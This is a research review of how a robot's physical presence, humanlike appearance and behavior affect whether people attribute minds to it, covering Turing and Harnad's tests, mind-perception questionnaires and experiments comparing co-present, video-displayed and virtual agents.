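# Physical presence, humanlike looks and humanlike behavior in attributing minds to robots

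## What robotic Turing tests assume about bodies and minds

Mind attribution means treating or judging something as having mental states, such as beliefs, intentions or pain. People do this with one another all day without noticing, and they also do it with pets and sometimes with robots. Researchers in human-robot interaction run experiments to find out which features of a robot encourage it.

A robot at a reception desk might tell a visitor that it is sorry, but it does not know where the office is. The visitor could also hear this from the same robot over a video link, or read it in a chatbot's window. If people attribute more of a mind to the robot at the desk, the reason might be that it is in the room, that it has a head and two arms, or that it looked up when the visitor came in. An experimenter has to separate these possible causes, and a reader has to check that the experiment did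 so.

The same question arises in an older argument about how to test machines for intelligence. The mathematician Alan Turing wanted the machine hidden so that a judge would go by its words alone, while the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wants the judge to see a robot that has to cope with the physical world. Both proposals make assumptions about how seeing a body affects the judge.

### Turing's screen

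In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version most people now know, the judge has to tell a human from a machine.

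Typing keeps tone of voice out of the game, and the rules also forbid the interrogator to see or touch the players. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalize a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The interrogator also may not ask for practical demonstrations, so the game doesn't test physical abilities such as strength, although players may boast about them.

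Turing thought sense organs might help a machine learn to pass his test, but the test itself did not examine them. Near the end of the paper he considers giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He also thought a machine could learn without legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as proof that education needs only two-way communication between teacher and pupil.

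Machines now do well in short versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report that language models passed a randomised test in which each judge typed to a person and a machine at the same time.

### Harnad's robot

Harnad accepts half of what the screen does. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, agrees that if a candidate can do everything people can do, its looks are a poor reason to deny it a mind. His complaint is that people can do a great deal besides type. They recognise objects, pick them up and describe what they have found. So the candidate should be a robot, and it should match humans in all of this as well as in conversation. He first called this the Total Turing Test and later T3, after its place in a series of levels. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, sets out the series:

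- **T2**: nobody could tell the candidate from a human pen-pal by its words, however long they corresponded.
- **T3**: nobody could tell the candidate from a human by anything it does, in words or in the physical world.
- **T4**: the candidate passes T3, and its internal workings also function like a human's, although its makers may have used synthetic materials.
- **T5**: the candidate matches a human physically, down to the last molecule.

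Harnad places what he calls toy models below T2. A chess program, for example, is recognizable as a machine as soon as someone wants anything but chess. He also requires a lifetime of testing at every level. In his view, fooling 70 percent of judges on one occasion has no scientific meaning, so a language model that goes undetected in a short conversation has not passed T2 as he defines it.

One reason to move from T2 to T3 is completeness. Harnad (2008) points out in *The Annotation Game* that a machine limited to email cannot go outside and see whether the moon is up. There are many wrong ways to build something that imitates a fragment of human ability, and fewer of them would pass a test of the full range.

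Harnad also thinks that words get connected to things through seeing and handling those things. Without some such connection, someone learning a first language from a dictionary alone would go from one unknown word to the next forever. In 1991 he therefore doubted that a machine without robotic abilities could pass even the typed test. Chatbots have made that view harder to defend. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits surprise at what ChatGPT can do, but he still denies that it understands, because it has no direct sensory and motor contact with what its words refer to.

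Harnad also relies on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Suppose a program passes T2 in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could carry out its instructions by hand, matching symbols by their shapes, and send back perfect replies without understanding any of them. He would be doing everything the program does, so running the program cannot be what produces understanding. Harnad then applies the same argument to a robot that has to see. If Searle receives only the output of the robot's cameras, he is doing only part of what the robot does, so his failure to see does not show that the robot cannot see. If he looks at the objects himself, he sees them. The argument therefore fails against T3, though a robot that passes T3 might still lack a mind.

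French (2000), in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, argues that only something with an essentially human body and a human life behind it could pass a rigorous version of the standard typed test, and that the test is therefore too hard to be useful. On this view the typed test needs no physical supplement, because typed questions can already probe what a body has been through. Harnad agrees that conversation draws on bodily experience but takes this as a reason to test the experience directly. The success of language models in short tests suggests that judges need a good deal of time or cunning to probe bodily experience through typed questions.

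These tests rest on the problem of other minds, which is that nobody can observe another person's experience. Turing remarked that people get round this difficulty with a polite convention that everyone thinks. Harnad argues that we grant other people minds because they behave as we do, so we have no ground for refusing the same to a robot that behaves no differently. He imagines nine friends of forty years who all turn out to be man-made. Some are built of biological molecules and some are not, and three do not bleed when cut. He concludes that we may not strip any of them of their civil rights.

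The argument contains two separate claims. The first is that it would be arbitrary to demand more of a robot than of a neighbour. The second is a psychological claim, which Harnad made in 2008 when he wrote that our reading of other people's minds depends only on what they do and not on what they are made of. The first claim could be true even if the second were false, since people might in fact judge by faces and be wrong to do so. Experiments can provide evidence about the psychological claim, and later sections discuss whether they support it.

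### What Harnad says about looks

Over nearly two decades, Harnad consistently argued that we should distinguish how a candidate looks and is built from what it can do, verbally or otherwise. In 2001 he wrote that other species look nothing like us and surely have minds, so a difference in looks is no sign that a mind is missing.

Looks and behavior are harder to separate in the face. Harnad requires a T3 robot to be capable of facial expression but leaves out facial shape. Blushing and pupil dilation arguably belong to T3 as well, though by 2008 he was asking whether blushing might be T4. Experimenters have the same problem, since a robot needs something like a face to be able to frown.

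A larger difficulty is that T3, unlike the typed test, has no screen to enforce the rule against judging by looks. A judge who watches a robot pick up a cup also sees its metal hand, so the test depends on judges who can disregard the metal. Harnad thought in 1991 that they could, because audiences had taken to the "loveable tin heroes" of *Star Wars*. That is thin evidence, and he noted himself that film robots have abilities far beyond those of real ones. His story of the nine friends does not help either. If nobody suspected them in forty years, they must have looked human, so the story cannot show that looks are irrelevant.

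*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a wordless Turing test in which a judge has one minute to decide whether a person is controlling a character. In the first trial, 20 adults faced six animated characters on a large television: a human, a robot, a penguin, a fish, a banana and a toilet. The researchers said that all six were autonomous, but a person controlled every one. Eight participants came to suspect a human controller behind at least one character. Four picked the human figure, and nobody picked the banana or the toilet. Participants also tended to set the human figure harder tasks. A character's looks may therefore affect both how judges test it and what they conclude, and Zhang and colleagues advise comparing only candidates with similar kinds of appearance. The trial was small and had no autonomous characters for comparison, so it supports this advice better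 than it supports any estimate of the size of the effect.

### Four meanings of "embodiment"

Papers on robots and minds often say that "embodiment" matters, but the word has too many meanings. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, list six notions of it from earlier work. The loosest requires only that a thing and its surroundings can affect each other, which is true of a bacterium. Under the strictest, only living bodies can think. They also observe that philosophers writing about embodiment have mostly meant the ability to sense and act, whereas the paper's own discussion of robots centres on bodily presence. For questions about mind attribution, four meanings need separate names.

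| Meaning | Something that has it | Something that lacks it | Does T3 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a physical body | A robot, wherever it is | A virtual agent: a computer-generated character on a screen or in virtual reality | Yes |
| Being co-present | A robot in the same room as the participant | The same robot on a video link | Only as an ability: the robot must be able to deal with people face to face |
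| Looking human | An android, which its makers intend people to mistake for a person | An industrial robot arm | No, apart from expressive movements |
| Being able to sense and act (sensorimotor capacity) | A robot that finds a cup and hands it over | A lifelike mannequin | Yes, at the full human level |

A humanoid falls between an android and a robot arm, with a roughly human body plan but the plain look of a machine. Usage of "co-present" varies. Deng and colleagues allow that a virtual agent can provide "copresence" and reserve "colocation" for a physical robot. In this report, a co-present robot is always a physical one in the participant's room.

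T3 requires a real body because it requires real performance. Harnad compares a simulated robot to a simulated aeroplane, which does not fly. A judge who exchanges emails with a simulated robot is running T2, the text-only test, and one who meets it in virtual reality is having her senses fooled. Whether the judge stands beside the robot is a matter of procedure, though a handshake would be hard to test remotely.

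Deng and colleagues point out that most social robots do no physical work but talk, gesture and look at people. Comparing such a robot in the room with the same robot on video changes its presence but leaves its sensorimotor capacity roughly the same. Even if the effect is large, the experimenter may learn little about the kind of body Harnad has in mind.

Even a Turing test with a robot in it can mainly test conversation. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people talk to a two-armed mobile robot, ask it about a university building and decide whether to hand it a package. A hidden person ran the robot for half of them, and the language model GPT-4o-mini ran it for the other half. Each participant gave four judgments, and 71 of the 136 were right, or 52 percent, no better than chance. Participants mostly answered "AI" in both conditions, 53 times out of 68 with the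 model and 50 out of 68 with the person. The person and the model used the same synthetic voice and triggered the same ready-made movements, so the main difference was in the conversation. Although the robot was physically present, the comparison between person and model was therefore close to a short spoken T2.

### Attributing a mind and having one

Hriscu and colleagues asked participants who was operating the robot, which is different from asking whether they thought the robot had a mind. A participant could answer "AI" and still feel that the robot understood her, or answer "human" and regard the robot as a puppet. Neither a guess about the operator nor a belief that the robot has a mind establishes whether it has one.

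In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that people are about to build machines that will be conscious if the believers in machine consciousness are right, and will only seem conscious if the sceptics are right. He considers this a substantive disagreement, and counting how many people find a robot lifelike cannot settle it. Turing made a related point when he called it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll.

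Harnad accepts that a robot could pass his own test, T3, and still feel nothing, since only the robot itself could know whether it feels anything. He still considers T3 better than T2 because a robot gives a judge more evidence than a pen-pal does, which makes it easier to detect a candidate that falls short. He also cautions that human mind-reading evolved for use on other humans and may mislead people when they apply it to artifacts, a concern that matters for every experiment in this field.

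An experiment in which people credit one robot with more feeling than another shows what leads people to attribute a mind, not what goes on in the robot. The result can depend on which measure of mind attribution the researchers chose.

Such experiments also differ from T3 in what the participant knows. They are closer to what Zhang and colleagues describe as the Garland Test, which the AI researcher Murray Shanahan took from the film *Ex Machina*. A machine passes this test if a person ascribes consciousness to it while knowing that it is an artifact. Shanahan told The Escapist that he thought the film's test much better than Turing's, in which the machine is hidden and succeeds by passing as human. In a typical laboratory study, the participant can see that she is dealing with a robot, and the researcher wants to know what she still attributes to it. Her answers can show whether people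 judge by performance even when looks and presence could sway them, as T3 requires, but not how she would treat a robot that she had taken for a person for forty years.

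## Choosing a measure of mind attribution

The field has no standard questionnaire for measuring mind attribution to robots. A participant who watches a robot pick up a cup might agree that it can see the cup, doubt that it can feel pain, and answer "no" when asked whether it has a mind. Whether she has attributed a mind to it depends on which answer the researcher counts. Several popular questionnaires treat mind attribution as one part of anthropomorphism, which means seeing human characteristics, bodily or mental, in something that is not human.

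### Rating what a robot can do and feel

One common approach is to ask about particular capacities. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) used online surveys to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities or one of six personal judgments, such as which character people liked more. In the fear survey, participants saw two characters at a time and marked on a five-point scale which was "more capable of feeling afraid or fearful". Each participant compared all 78 possible pairs. The researchers analyzed 2,399 completed surveys.

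They then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group capacities that had similar patterns of scores across the characters, and found two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Citing the study, Theriault and Young (2014) write that people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear.

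Agency and experience scores were related to different moral judgments. Across the 13 characters, how much people thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. A study that reports only a total score would miss this difference.

Participants in Gray and colleagues' survey judged Kismet from a photograph and a short description, without meeting the robot. According to the description, Kismet perceives social signals and delivers "his own signals back" through gaze, expression and babbling. The scores are also relative, so Kismet's would have changed if the survey had included different characters. The 18 capacities do not include seeing, hearing or touching, which is a serious gap for studying sensorimotor capacity.

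Researchers disagree about whether two is the right number of dimensions. In the 2007 data, experience accounted for 88 percent of the variance and agency for 8 percent. Consciousness was related almost equally to both dimensions.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that the survey shows how people sort characters, not how they sort capacities. People may rank a baby, a dog and a robot in the same order for joy as for pain without thinking that joy and pain have much to do with each other. Weisman and colleagues therefore had participants rate a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities and looked at which ones went together. They ran four studies, the last with 21 entities from a stapler to an adult human, and each time found three groups:

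- **Body**: hunger, pain, tiredness and fear.
- **Heart**: embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong.
- **Mind**: remembering, seeing, detecting sounds and making choices.

When the researchers switched to the 2007 method of comparing characters, they again found two dimensions, agency and experience. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the task.

*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also finds three dimensions, but their contents differ somewhat. Affect covers bodily feelings and emotions. Moral and mental regulation includes telling right from wrong, planning and working out what others think. Reality interaction covers perceiving, learning, communicating and moving. Malle in effect splits agency in two, because he doubts that memory, morality and planning form one natural group. When he asked people which capacities they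 would want a robot to have, he found five dimensions, because affect divided into negative and positive feelings, and moral and mental regulation divided into moral and social thinking. His 20-item scale can produce either three scores or five.

A rival model has only one dimension, on which beings have more or less mind. Its developers had every participant rate a wide range of humans, animals and other entities. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025) gives their measure 62 percent on a 13-point checklist of good scale development. The missing points include any report of reliability.

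These results conflict less than they seem to. Ratings of most capacities will probably rise together across a stone, a dog and an adult human, but people asked only about a robot will more readily grant it sight than pain. Comparing two versions of a robot is much like the second case, so an experimenter should score each capacity separately. She can average the scores later, but she cannot recover them from a single general rating.

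A high score on any of these scales shows that participants will credit the robot with those capacities, but not always that they attribute a mind to it. For example, one of Malle's reality-interaction items is "moving on their own", which people could say of a robot vacuum cleaner without thinking it has a mind.

### Explaining what a robot did

Researchers can instead show people something a robot has done and ask them to explain it. This method draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining or predicting behavior by beliefs and desires, without necessarily believing that those beliefs and desires exist. In the design stance, people rely on how a thing was built to work, as a driver does when she expects the brake pedal to slow the car.

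*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) presents the InStance Test, which uses iCub, a child-sized humanoid. Each of the 34 items has three photographs of iCub doing something, above a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Scores run from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

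The 106 Italian speakers who took the test averaged 40.73. Averages for single items ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so answers depended heavily on the scene. Marchesi and colleagues compared the overall average with 0 and concluded that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance. This comparison is weak evidence, because people who moved the slider at random would also have averaged above 0. Better evidence comes from the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots. Their answers clustered toward the two ends of the slider, and 27 of them averaged above 50.

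A high score means that a participant preferred the mentalistic explanation to the mechanistic one paired with it, so a clumsily worded mechanistic sentence can raise the score. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated the sentences from 0 (mechanistic) to 10 (mentalistic). The sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3, and the researchers rewrote 15 pairs.

The InStance Test also lacks a good agent to compare with iCub. When Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, participants found the task very strange and the actor robotic. Mechanical explanations, such as motor calibration, don't fit a person. A machine without eyes is also unsuitable, because some items mention gaze or surprise at seeing something. The test can therefore show whether an experience with iCub changes how people explain its behavior, but it cannot compare iCub with an industrial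 arm.

Researchers can compare a robot with a human if they don't ask participants to choose directly between mechanical and mental explanations. Thellman et al. (2017) had people judge the behavior of a person or a humanoid robot from pictures and short descriptions. According to Marchesi and colleagues, participants explained the behavior of both in similar mental terms but were less confident when they rated the robot.

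*The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021), the successor to the InStance Test, kept only 12 of the items given to 353 French speakers. These formed two groups, scenes of iCub with a person, which averaged 50.78, and scenes of iCub alone, which averaged 30.62. The person's presence may not explain the gap, because the scenes also showed different actions, but a researcher should still report the two groups separately.

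The scores for both groups correlated with ratings of iCub's agency, sociability and animacy on an anthropomorphism scale, at between 0.26 and 0.44. Even at 0.44, the two instruments share only about a fifth of their variation, so neither can replace the other. Another check is harder to interpret. Spatola and colleagues initially expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to adopt the intentional stance less often. The correlations were instead positive, at 0.22 and 0.26, but the researchers still count them as support.

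### Rating how humanlike a robot seems

The Godspeed questionnaires, among the most widely used in human-robot interaction, cover anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. On the anthropomorphism scale, participants rate a robot between five pairs of opposites: fake and natural, machinelike and humanlike, unconscious and conscious, artificial and lifelike, moving rigidly and moving elegantly. Only the pair about consciousness is directly about having a mind. An android that a participant rates 5 out of 5 on the other four pairs and 1 on consciousness still averages 4.2 on the scale.

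This is a particular problem in experiments about looks. If researchers give one robot a human face and then ask how humanlike it is, a higher score may show only that participants noticed the face.

The catalogue gives Godspeed a mark of 23 percent. The gaps listed in HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) include the lack of any account of how the scale's developers arrived at the items. A low mark means the developers skipped a step or did not report it. The catalogue's *Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?* warns that a low mark alone is no reason to avoid a scale.

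A highly rated scale may not suit the research question. The newer Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism scores 92 percent in the HRI Scale Database. According to HRI Scale Database's *Scale of Social Robot Anthropomorphism (SSRA)* (2025), its developers define anthropomorphism by humanlike appearance, social intelligence and emotional capacity together. A rise in a robot's total score alone therefore cannot show which of these perceptions changed.

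### Asking whether a robot has a mind

Researchers can also ask people outright whether a robot has a mind. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, distinguish the answer from a capacity rating. In their view, people form impressions of what a robot can do and also decide what sort of thing it is.

They reanalyzed six earlier studies, with 967 participants in all, to see how the two are related. Everyone had met or watched Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person, in scenes ranging from play to immoral behavior. Participants rated Ray from 1 to 7 on Malle's 20 items and answered yes or no when asked whether it had a mind.

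Ratings of Ray's feelings best predicted whether participants said it had a mind. Each extra point on the affect scale multiplied the odds of a "yes" by 1.76, with the other ratings held constant. An extra point for reality interaction multiplied the odds by 1.40. For someone with an even chance of saying "yes", an extra point would raise that chance to about 64 percent for affect and about 58 percent for reality interaction. Ratings of social and moral ability made no reliable difference. These figures do not show which judgment came first, so participants may have decided that Ray had a mind and then rated its feelings to match.

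One of the six studies shows how much results can differ between measures. In that study, 106 students socialized, worked or played with Ray in the same room.

| Measure | Result for Ray | Conclusion a researcher might draw |
|---|---|---|
| Reality interaction | 4.80 out of 7 | People attribute a fair amount of mind |
| Social and moral ability | 3.73 out of 7 | People are lukewarm |
| Affect | 2.55 out of 7 | People attribute little mind |
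| "Does it have a mind?" | 47 percent "yes" | People are split |

The same participants rated the same robot in every row. A researcher who used only the reality-interaction items could have reported that participants attributed a fair degree of mind to Ray, while one who used only the affect items could have reported that they attributed little.

In five of the studies, between 38 and 56 percent of participants said that Ray had a mind. The paper's summary gives 70 percent for the sixth, but its regression implies about 30 percent, probably because someone swapped the two answers. Anyone reusing the figure would need to check it against the data.

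A participant who answers "yes" is willing to apply the word "mind" to the robot, but the answer doesn't show what she means by it. A "no" can be just as hard to interpret. Koban and Banks point out that people may deny that a robot has a mind because it is artificial or has no soul, whatever capacities they think it has.

### Using mental terms and believing them

People use mental terms for many things that they do not think have minds. They call a phone stupid when its speech recognition fails. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people described geometric shapes moving on film as if the shapes had wants and intentions. A participant who says that iCub is curious may likewise not think that it has a mind.

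Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, distinguish which mental states people ascribe to robots from whether people think robots really have them. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, use Dennett's stances to explain how people can regard a social robot as a designed artefact and still interact with it as if it were a real agent.

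One philosophical objection to separating the two questions is that, on a plain reading, attributing a belief to a robot just means believing that the robot has it. Someone who only talks as if iCub were curious would then have attributed nothing to it, while someone who says nothing but is convinced that the robot is watching her would have attributed a good deal. On this view, people's remarks and questionnaire answers are evidence of mind attribution, not the attribution itself.

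The objection is partly about what "mind attribution" means. If the term covers treating a robot as if it had a mind, as well as judging that it has one, then as-if talk is still some evidence of it. But researchers have to say which of the two they measured, and most questionnaires do not separate them. A follow-up question would help. When a participant says that the robot wanted the cup, the researcher can ask whether the participant meant this literally, as shorthand for what the program does, or in the way people talk about a character in a story. Participants should also be able to answer that they have no view.

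### Measuring without asking

People may be unwilling to say that a machine has a mind, and they may not know how they think about it. Indirect measures are meant to avoid both problems.

In a gaze-following task, a face looks to one side and a target then appears on that side or the other. People usually respond faster when the target is where the face looked. Researchers take a larger speed advantage as a sign that participants treat the eyes as seeing something, as Abubshait and Wiese did with robot faces. But arrows also shift people's attention, and nobody thinks arrows can see, so a gaze effect alone is weak evidence of mind attribution.

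False-belief tasks come from research on child development. In the usual story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket understands that her belief is out of date. Researchers can put a robot in Sally's place.

Marchesi and colleagues explain why the false-belief test is not a test of the intentional stance. A child who says that Sally will look in the box gets Sally's belief wrong but may still be explaining her behavior by a belief. An adult may also give the right answer about a robot without attributing a belief to it, by reasoning that its camera did not record the move, which is the design stance.

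Brain imaging can show whether regions that are active when people think about other people's minds are also active when they interact with a robot. Krach and colleagues, for instance, scanned people playing a game against opponents that ranged from a computer to a human. Activity in these regions does not reveal what a participant believes. It can also depend on whether the participant thinks a person is controlling the robot, so researchers need to tell every group the same thing about who or what controls it.

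Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Socially interactive behavior appeared to affect this pattern. They also found conflicting results, which they traced to different sources of evidence, such as self-report versus non-verbal behavior or brain data.

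Most measures of mind attribution would probably distinguish a laptop from a person. The choice of measure matters more when an experimenter compares two similar robots, or the same robot in the room and on a screen, because the differences in attributed mind are likely to be smaller.

The gaze task measures a quick response, while the questionnaire measures a considered judgment, and a robot's looks might affect one without affecting the other. A participant can follow a robot's gaze within a fraction of a second and, when asked, sincerely deny that it has a mind. Treating the non-verbal data as what people really think would therefore be the wrong way to settle the conflict.

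### Rules for choosing

1. Start from the claim. A study of whether people think a robot can feel needs items on experience or affect. If the claim is that people think it has a mind, ask them that as well, and have half the participants answer it before the capacity items in case one set of answers influences the other.

2. Keep whatever the experiment varies out of the outcome score. If only one robot has a human face, report ratings of "humanlike" separately, as a check that participants noticed. The item "moving on their own" raises the same problem when one robot moves and the other stands still.

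3. Check that every question makes sense for every robot in the study. Questions about gaze do not suit a robot without eyes. Malle dropped hunger from one of his robot studies because it plainly did not apply.

4. To compare results across studies, use ratings of each robot on its own. A score from pairwise comparisons depends on which other characters the researchers included.

5. Report each group of capacities separately, and check its reliability in the new sample. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items on a scale, was between 0.74 and 0.78 for the four reality-interaction items in five of Koban and Banks's studies but only 0.63 in the other. Real differences between robots are harder to detect with a less reliable scale.

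6. Add an indirect measure if participants might be embarrassed to say what they think, and include a control for simpler explanations, such as an arrow in a gaze task. Decide before collecting the data what it would mean if the indirect measure and the questionnaire disagreed. Otherwise it is too easy to believe whichever one gives the expected result.

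## Comparing a robot in the room with an agent on a screen

Suppose one group of people talks to a robot across a desk and rates its understanding at 5 out of 7, and another group talks to an animated character on a monitor and rates its understanding at 4. We can't tell from these two conditions whether presence added the point, because the robot is a physical machine as well as being in the room. A robot on a video link is physical but not in the room, and it might have scored 4, 5, or something in between.

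### The three-way design

Researchers can separate the two differences by adding an on-screen robot, a real machine somewhere else that participants see by video. In *Role of embodiment and presence in human perception of robots' facial cues*, Mollahosseini, Abdollahi and colleagues (2018) built their experiments around the three resulting contrasts.

| Contrast | What differs | What stays the same |
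|---|---|---|
| On-screen robot against virtual agent | Being physical | Both appear on a screen |
| Co-present robot against on-screen robot | Being in the room | Both are physical |
| Co-present robot against virtual agent | Being physical and being in the room | Neither |

The last difference is the sum of the other two. If the virtual agent scores 3, the on-screen robot 3.5 and the co-present robot 5, then being physical adds half a point and being in the room adds a point and a half.

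Combining two factors, type of agent (robot or virtual agent) and location (in the room or on a screen), would give four conditions. The design has only three, because a virtual agent cannot be in the room in the way a robot can. Experimenters can therefore measure the effect of being physical when the agent is on a screen, and the effect of being in the room when the agent is a robot, but they cannot tell whether being physical would matter more in the room than on a screen.

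The first contrast also works only if participants realise that the robot on the screen is a real machine. *The virtual and the physical* (Mutlu, 2020) argues that people bring different expectations to physical and virtual agents, even when much the same technology runs both. Participants who mistake a video of a robot for an animation will bring the expectations they have of virtual agents, so it is worth asking them afterwards what they thought they saw.

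Few experiments compare a physically present robot with both a remote robot and a simulated one. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) note in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality* that only 11 of the 65 experiments Deng and colleagues reviewed compared more than two kinds of embodiment. In *Socially assistive robotics for post-stroke rehabilitation*, an early example of a three-way comparison, people solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a robot on the table, a robot in another room on a live link, or a simulated robot.

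Readers also have to check what each paper means by "presence", because sorting studies by the word in the abstract will misclassify some of them. Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, compared a robot with an animated character and attributed the difference in people's reactions to the robot's "physical presence", but added that reactions would be similar if the robot were somewhere else. They evidently meant that the robot was a real object, which is the first contrast in the table, not the second. *Does the Goal Matter?*, a 2021 experiment on facial mimicry, classes its virtual agent as co-present but not its video-recorded robot.

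### The Nursebot experiment

Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*, used Nursebot, a 53-inch-tall humanoid with moving eyebrows, eyelids and mouth, and a computer agent they made to look like it. Each of 113 participants had one 10- to 15-minute health interview with either the agent on a monitor, the agent projected on a large screen, the robot projected live on that screen, or the robot in the room. The robot or agent asked its questions aloud and the participant typed the answers. Most questions were about exercise, diet or flossing, but a few were more awkward, such as whether the participant had ever said something to hurt someone.

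| | Agent on monitor | Agent projected | Robot projected | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Lifelikeness (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Words disclosed about own bad behavior | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Pieces of advice recalled | 2.5 (both agents together) | 2.5 (both agents together) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Head width and viewing distance, in inches | 4.5 at 21 | 13 at 50 | about 8 at 50 | 8 at 44 |

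Projecting the agent on the large screen added 0.2 points of lifelikeness. Replacing it with a real robot shown on the same screen added 0.4, and bringing the robot into the room added 0.5. On these averages, being in the room seems to matter slightly more than having a physical body.

The significance tests do not support that ranking. Powers and colleagues' planned comparison of both agents with both robots was significant (F = 10, p < .001), but the two rob conditions did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the two agent conditions. The researchers noticed afterwards that the robot in the room differed from the other three conditions taken together (F = 9.8, p < .001), but two of those three were agents, so this comparison mixes being nearby with being physical. The planned comparison also mixes them, because about half the people in the robot conditions had the robot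 in front of them. Comparing the projected agent with the projected robot would isolate being physical, but the paper reports no separate test of that difference. The experiment shows that people found the robots more lifelike than their animated likeness, but not how much of that difference came from having the robot in the room.

The lifelikeness scale, like most of the Godspeed anthropomorphism items, measured only how humanlike, lifelike, natural and machinelike the robot or agent seemed, which is also different from attributing a mind to it. Participants also rated traits such as competence, trustworthiness and responsiveness. Both planned comparisons were significant for these traits, with higher ratings for the robots than for the agents, and for the robot in the room than for the projected one. Responsiveness, for instance, averaged 4.91 for the robot in the room and 4.37 for the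 projected robot. These ratings are closer to a judgment about a mind, but people can call a navigation system competent without attributing a mind to it.

Disclosure may be better evidence that people attribute a mind to a machine, because people tend to hold back in front of someone who might judge them. Participants wrote significantly less about their own bad behavior to the robots than to the agents, and Powers and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants worried about the robots' opinion of them. If so, the robot did not have to be in the room to cause that worry, since the two robot conditions differed by less than one word, even though people described the robot more favorably when it was in the room. The word counts could also have other explanations, and the conditions did not differ significantly in whether participants admitted bad behavior at all.

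The poorer recall also complicates the comparison, because people who took in less of the conversation were judging the robot on somewhat different evidence. The robot had mentioned crosswords, arithmetic, games such as chess, and reading as ways to keep the mind active. People who met it in the room later recalled 1.4 of these on average, significantly fewer than the 2.0 recalled by those who met the projected robot. The robot groups together also remembered significantly less than the agent groups. The groups did not differ on multiple-choice questions. Powers and colleagues suspect that the robot was distracting. Some participants, especially those who met the robot in the room, were also not fluent in English and struggled with its synthetic voice, although the analysis adjusted for how well people said they had understood it.

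*Anthropomorphic Interactions with a Robot and Robot-like Agent* (Kiesler, Powers and colleagues, 2008) reports that people anthropomorphized the co-present robot most. This supports an effect of physical presence on anthropomorphism, but not on mind attribution specifically. The result is probably not independent of the 2007 paper, which has the same authors, health interview and main comparisons, and may well describe the same participants. A reviewer should check for this overlap before counting both papers. The 2007 paper reports no difference in the calories people ate from a bowl of snacks during the questionnaire, while the 2008 paper reports that they ate less with the co-present robot.

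### The same robot, live and on video

The cleanest test of physical presence compares a robot in the room with video of the same robot, rather than with a virtual agent. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011) had participants move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. But when the robot was in the room, they were more likely to go along with an unusual request from it and gave it more personal space.

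Bainbridge and colleagues tested whether the video robot was at a disadvantage only because its gestures were harder to understand, since a flat picture makes it difficult to see where an arm is pointing. They ran a further video condition with extra three-dimensional information about the gestures, which Mara and colleagues describe as a second screen showing the scene from above. The co-present robot still had the advantage, so ambiguous gestures are not the whole explanation.

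The physical robot's advantage is harder to interpret as evidence of mind attribution. A person who carries out a robot's strange request may be taking the intentional stance, assuming that the robot has a reason for it. She may also feel watched, or think the experimenter wants her to obey. Personal space is even weaker evidence. People keep clear of a machine that could hit them whether or not they think it has a mind, and a robot on a screen cannot hit them.

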